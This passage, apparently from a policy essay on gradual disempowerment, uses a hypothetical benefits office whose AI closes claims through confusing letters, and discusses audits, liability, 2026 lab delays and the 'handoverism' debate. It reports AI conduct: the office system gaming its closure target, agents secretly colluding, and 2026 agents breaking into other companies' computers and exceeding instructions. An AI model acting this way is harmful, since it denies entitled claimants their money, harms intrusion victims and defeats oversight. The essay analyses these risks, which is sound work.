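The work on collusion and the comparison of Qwen with Llama used model internals, and *AuditBench* tried both internal tools and questioning. Sharma and colleagues used conversations and user ratings. Zhu and colleagues propose combining internals with records of what a system does. None of them used economic data, though detecting the change in the two-firm market would require it.

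The table sorts some of the main questions by the evidence that could answer them, from the inside of one model outwards.

| Evidence | Questions |
|---|---|
| Internals of one model, together with behavioural tests | Does the model secretly favour a company, government or person? Does it have a political slant? Does it encourage users it represents as dependent? |
| Internals and messages of several agents | Are some of the agents secretly cooperating? Did they decide to, or did they only receive an instruction? |
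| Records of a whole AI system | Which step or handover caused a bad decision? Did a person have time to check it? |
| Conversations with the same people over months or years | Do people defer more to AI the longer they use it? Do they later regret it? |
| An institution's files and staff | What share of decisions has it handed over, and which ones? How often do people overrule the AI? Could they still do the work without it? |
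| Surveys and experiments with the public | Does a model's slant change what people believe or how they vote? |
| Economic data | Do organisations that delegate more grow faster, and is delegation the reason? Do wages fall as a share of income? |
| Political and historical data | Do governments treat citizens worse when they depend less on their work and taxes? |

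## Whether better knowledge would change what institutions do

Researchers could answer every question in that table without changing how any office behaves. One reader objected to agentic interpretability for this reason, saying that the problem was incentives rather than a lack of understanding. The benefits office is a good test of this objection because we can easily imagine knowing everything about its AI system.

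Suppose the ministry judges the office by how many cases it closes, and the office lets the system decide claims. Of 100,000 claims a year, the system closes 12,000 because the claimants stopped answering its letters. About 5,000 of those claimants were entitled to £4,000 each. A perfect audit then finds that the system, as in the earlier example, writes confusing letters because they close cases. Nobody disputes the finding, but the ministry rewards the office for closing cases and saves £20 million a year in unpaid benefits.

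### Who could act on the audit

| Who | What they could do | What they would gain | What they would lose | When they would probably ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Change the target and bring back caseworkers | Credit for fixing a scandal, if there is one | The savings, and good closure figures | The audit is secret |
| Court | Order the office to reopen cases | Little, beyond upholding the law | Time, and perhaps good relations with the government | No claimant sues |
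| Public auditor | Publish the finding and check again next year | A reputation for catching failures | The office's cooperation | Its job is to check costs |
| Another agency thinking of buying the system | Refuse it, or demand changes | Fewer appeals | Cheap closures | Its own ministry counts closures too |
| Voter | Vote against the government | Safer benefits if she ever needs them | Perhaps higher taxes | She has never claimed and cares more about other issues |

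The 5,000 people who gave up have the most to gain, but they can act only by suing or voting. They make up one in 8,000 of an electorate of 40 million, and many of them don't know that the letters were the problem.

Similarly, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, calculated welfare debts automatically by averaging people's yearly income, and it billed many people for money they didn't owe. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method didn't fit the law, but the scheme went ahead. The government gave up the method only in November 2019, five years after the warning, under pressure from a claimant's court case that it conceded the same month.

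The minister's choice can be put as a sum. Let p be the chance that someone proves the fault in court, L what losing would cost the ministry, and C what it would cost to fix the system. If she cares only about money, she fixes it when

pL > C

Suppose that fixing the fault for a year costs £23 million, with £20 million going to benefits and £3 million to staff. Losing in court would cost £35 million, because the ministry would owe the same £20 million plus £15 million in compensation and legal fees. Before the audit, the claimants' lawyers have only lapsed claims that look ordinary. If p, the chance of losing in court, is 5 per cent, ignoring the fault costs £1.75 million on average, so she ignores it. Publishing the audit might raise p to 80 per cent. She would then fix the fault, because ignoring it would cost £28 million on average.

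If the ministry keeps the audit secret, p stays at 5 per cent. If the courts can order only back payments, L falls to £20 million, and even certain defeat would cost less than the fix. Interpretability can raise p, but legislators and judges set L. Raising L alone would have no effect unless the penalty exceeded £460 million, because p would still be 5 per cent. An honest AI adviser of the kind Davidson hopes for would give the minister the same figures, and in several of these cases her cheapest choice would be to do nothing.

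### Making the finding expensive to ignore

Liability is the most direct way to raise L. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from being sued. Mowshowitz quotes the passage and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both think liability can't keep AI safe without regulation.

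A standard of reasonable care would make better tools matter even to companies that don't want them. Once a cheap check for this fault exists, a supplier that skips it will find it harder to claim it was careful. But the same standard may discourage suppliers from looking, because claimants' lawyers could demand whatever they found. The supplier in the example could also reasonably argue that it delivered the closures the office paid for. Liability would do little about the wider danger, because a court needs a claimant, an injury and somebody who caused it, and a citizen can't sue because her government needs people slightly less than it did last year.

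Governments could also write checks into their contracts. Suppose the supplier earns £1 for each case it closes, caseworkers reopen a random 2 per cent, and the supplier pays a penalty F for every wrongful closure they find. A wrongful closure then costs the supplier 0.02F on average, so it stops being profitable once F is more than £50. Nobody has to look inside the model, and reopening 2,000 cases a year would help a few caseworkers keep up their skills. Interpretability would help if the caseworkers couldn't tell from the file why a claimant had given up. But an office judged on its closure figures would probably have little reason to sign such a contract unless a finance ministry or parliament forced it to.

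Mandatory audits would remove the choice about whether to look, but existing AI laws mostly require tests and documents. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and lets the European Commission request access to a model, including its source code. It doesn't specifically require evidence from activations, but the existing wording could cover interpretability tools if they became good enough to count as state of the art. Research might therefore strengthen the law without an amendment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, relies on published safety frameworks and reports. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and actually uses another.

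Legislators are moving towards outside audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a 269-page draft bill in the US Congress that would make developers of frontier models hire licensed auditors to check them regularly. It would go further than SB 315, an Illinois law which also covers third-party audits. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training or deployment as well. Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing but points out that the big companies already test their models, and he asks what would happen after a bad result. In the minister's sum, an auditor who can only publish results raises p, while one who can switch the system off raises L.

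These proposals are mainly about the companies that build models, so an auditor might never visit the benefits office. The EU AI Act does treat using AI to decide who gets public benefits as high-risk. Once its duties for high-risk uses take effect, a claimant will be able to ask the office to explain the system's part in the decision. The office could truthfully reply that her claim lapsed because she didn't answer a letter. For slow risks, the most useful part of the US draft may be its initiatives to find out how AI affects the labour market, which aren't about models at all.

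Agreements are different because a lack of knowledge can itself stop people from acting. A company may be willing to slow down only if its rival does too. Say it gains 3 if both slow down and loses 6 if it slows down alone. It should slow down only if it thinks the chance that its rival will keep its word is above two thirds, since 3q is greater than 6(1 − q) when q > 2/3. An inspector who raises the company's estimate of that chance from a half to nine tenths changes its decision, even though its goals stay the same.

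OpenAI says it is in roughly this position. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports the company saying that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. To address this, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators permanently inside each company. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects voluntary standards to work better if evaluators can verify them, though he says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

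Ministries could make a similar agreement about delegation, for example that no office will let an AI refuse a claim unless a person has considered it. But to check this, an inspector would need records of staffing and of the time officials spent on each case, which the model's activations wouldn't contain.

### What moved the companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back a model in the autumn of 2026, and neither seems to have done so because of something researchers found in its activations. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced safety concerns and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's testers could see such behaviour without examining the model's internals, so the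 decision seems to have been based on behavioural evidence.

It is a fair example of knowledge changing what a company does. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, though no law forced it to hold the model back. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also bad for business, since customers don't want an assistant that breaks into things. The office's system, by contrast, stays within its instructions and saves its owner money. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November, so the decision delayed the company by a couple of months at most.

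The reasons for Anthropic's delay are less clear. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, he said the decision was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by a credible concern that one had occurred. He said the company had set itself a higher standard. It wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its computer systems, but that is not evidence about the inside of a model.

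The year's incidents had helped persuade Amodei that companies should slow down, even if he is right that no incident triggered the delay. In September he had given two reasons for his new caution, according to The Indian Express, and one was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

His other reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. People can measure this trend without waiting for a disaster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to KTVU, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. The estimate may not have caused the delay, but it is closer to the kind of evidence needed for slow risks than any break-in is.

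Interpretability could influence later decisions. Anthropic says that before it trains with a major change to its algorithms, it will assess whether the change makes models harder to monitor. The same worry also motivated its interpretability team's change of priorities. OpenAI proposes requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before passing certain levels of capability, with the first test focused on whether people can still monitor the models. If companies followed these rules, poor understanding of a model would delay its release, which would give them a commercial reason to pay for better tools.

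Outsiders can't easily tell whether they keep to them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, as a risk factor in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The blogger believes that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is the same calculation the minister made, with investors in place of claimants. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise.

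Visible incidents are a poor guide to harm that doesn't produce incidents. KTVU lists six events from July to September 2026 that won support for a more cautious approach. In five of them, AI agents broke into other people's computers or appear to have tried to, and the sixth is OpenAI's halted rollout. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its own systems. Google took four months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* had made inquiries. A journalist can ask about a break-in because it has a date and a victim. The harm at the benefits office is harder to notice, because 5,000 people lose £4,000 each over a year and every file records that the claimant didn't reply.

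Responses to incidents also affect what people work on. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. This is sensible after a summer of break-ins, but the work would not measure how many decisions the company's customers have stopped making themselves.

### Would developers hand over power knowingly?

In November 2026 people in the industry began arguing about "handoverism". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, defines it as the idea that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI gently and by choice. If the leading companies intended this, explaining gradual disempowerment to them would be pointless.

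The evidence that AI labs intend to hand power to AI systems is thin. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a big AI lab who didn't want humanity to end up under a benevolent AI but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. On 25 November, Axios, also citing unnamed sources, reported a common view inside Anthropic that people should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of a follow-up story, mentions an Anthropic slide from several years ago about an imagined "utopia ruled by god in a box".

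Every leader who has spoken on the record rejects the idea of handing control to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already written that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said people should not accept a handover of society. Anthropic's Dario Amodei answered Axios the same day. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he said that legitimacy and self-determination matter more than efficiency, and that this argument against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic.

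All of them have commercial interests. Dean Ball, who called handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, works for one of Anthropic's competitors. He also said that people who hold the view don't always think it's good, and expecting a handover is different from planning one.

Amodei's reply more usefully distinguishes between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, on which his view is mixed. The benefits office's work of deciding whether a family can pay its rent is both a specific task and part of governing. If every office automates its own tasks for good reasons, AI could end up doing much of the work of government without anyone having proposed that it should govern.

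Amodei says that society, governments, companies and individual consumers should each decide some of the tasks to automate, with no single decision-maker settling them all. That seems right for cars, but the two-firm market showed how separate decisions can lead to a loss of influence that nobody chose. He accepts that slowing or stopping some uses of AI may make sense to give people time to adapt, but somebody with authority over the whole market would have to decide to do that.

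*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft posted for discussion, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and says that people can do one without the other. A commenter on the draft described a president who makes all her own decisions but bases them on briefings written by an AI, and thought this began to look like a disguised handover of decisions. The same might be true of an official who formally makes every decision but signs 300 refusals a day because an AI system recommended them.

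Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raises the more basic objection that no democratic process chose to build this technology. Amodei has said that some form of joint oversight by elected governments might be the right direction but would take years. Meanwhile, companies are making decisions that an oversight body might have wanted to make.

OpenAI's position is closer to the argument about gradual disempowerment than one might expect from a company that sells AI. *People must remain in control of the future*, its essay of 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it far exceeds human understanding. The company suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower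 is better, and a model that gives every correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. But such a limit would restrict only the models, so the office could still hand over all its decisions to a system well below the first threshold.

OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, praises the essay but argues that saying "handover is not the plan" is not a plan. He expects strong forces to push towards a handover whatever the companies say. He thinks that if nobody can find a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, people should stop trying to build one.

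The dispute suggests that the leaders of these companies have heard the warning and, at least in public, accept much of it. They lack an arrangement that would make it safe for each of them to act on the warning. They probably also lack details, such as which offices can no longer do their own work, and better measurement could supply those.

### When a good audit speeds up delegation

Some people would hand power to an AI once it passed an audit. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction. She asks how anyone could determine that. A tool that seemed to show an AI was aligned would remove the main reason not to hand over power, whether or not the result was right.

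The same could happen in an ordinary office. Suppose the ministry drops its target and the supplier repairs the system. The office still gives the system only 20 per cent of its 100,000 claims, because staff think it gets 3 per cent wrong. Caseworkers get 2 per cent wrong. That makes 600 wrong decisions by the system and 1,600 by caseworkers, 2,200 in all. Then an audit reports that the repaired system gets only 1 per cent wrong, and the office gives it 90 per cent of the claims.

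| | Claims decided by people | Wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 80,000 | 2,200 |
| After the audit, if it is right | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| After the audit, if the true rate is still 3 per cent | 10,000 | 2,900 |

If the audit is wrong, the office makes 700 more bad decisions a year than before, and it has fewer people left who might notice. An office that only counted errors would still delegate unless it thought the audit had more than a 61 per cent chance of being wrong, the point at which the expected number of errors returns to 2,200. So even a rather unreliable audit could justify a lot of delegation.

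A fluent explanation could have the same effect as a mistaken audit, since an official who finds the system's reasons convincing has less cause to check them. Under the EU AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems should be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, but this awareness may not help an official who has 300 cases to finish by the evening.

For someone worried about gradual disempowerment, the second row of the table is nearly as troubling as the third. In that row, the audit is accurate and claimants get better decisions, but the number of claims decided by people still falls from 80,000 to 10,000. Within a few years, the office might be unable to take the work back if the ministry changed the target again.

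The ministry could accept the audit and still require caseworkers to decide at least 20 per cent of claims. If a caseworker's decision costs £10 and the system's costs £1, having caseworkers decide the extra 10,000 claims would cost an additional £90,000 a year. It would also lead to about 100 more wrong decisions, and a minister would have to explain to those claimants why the office had given their cases to caseworkers when the system was more accurate.
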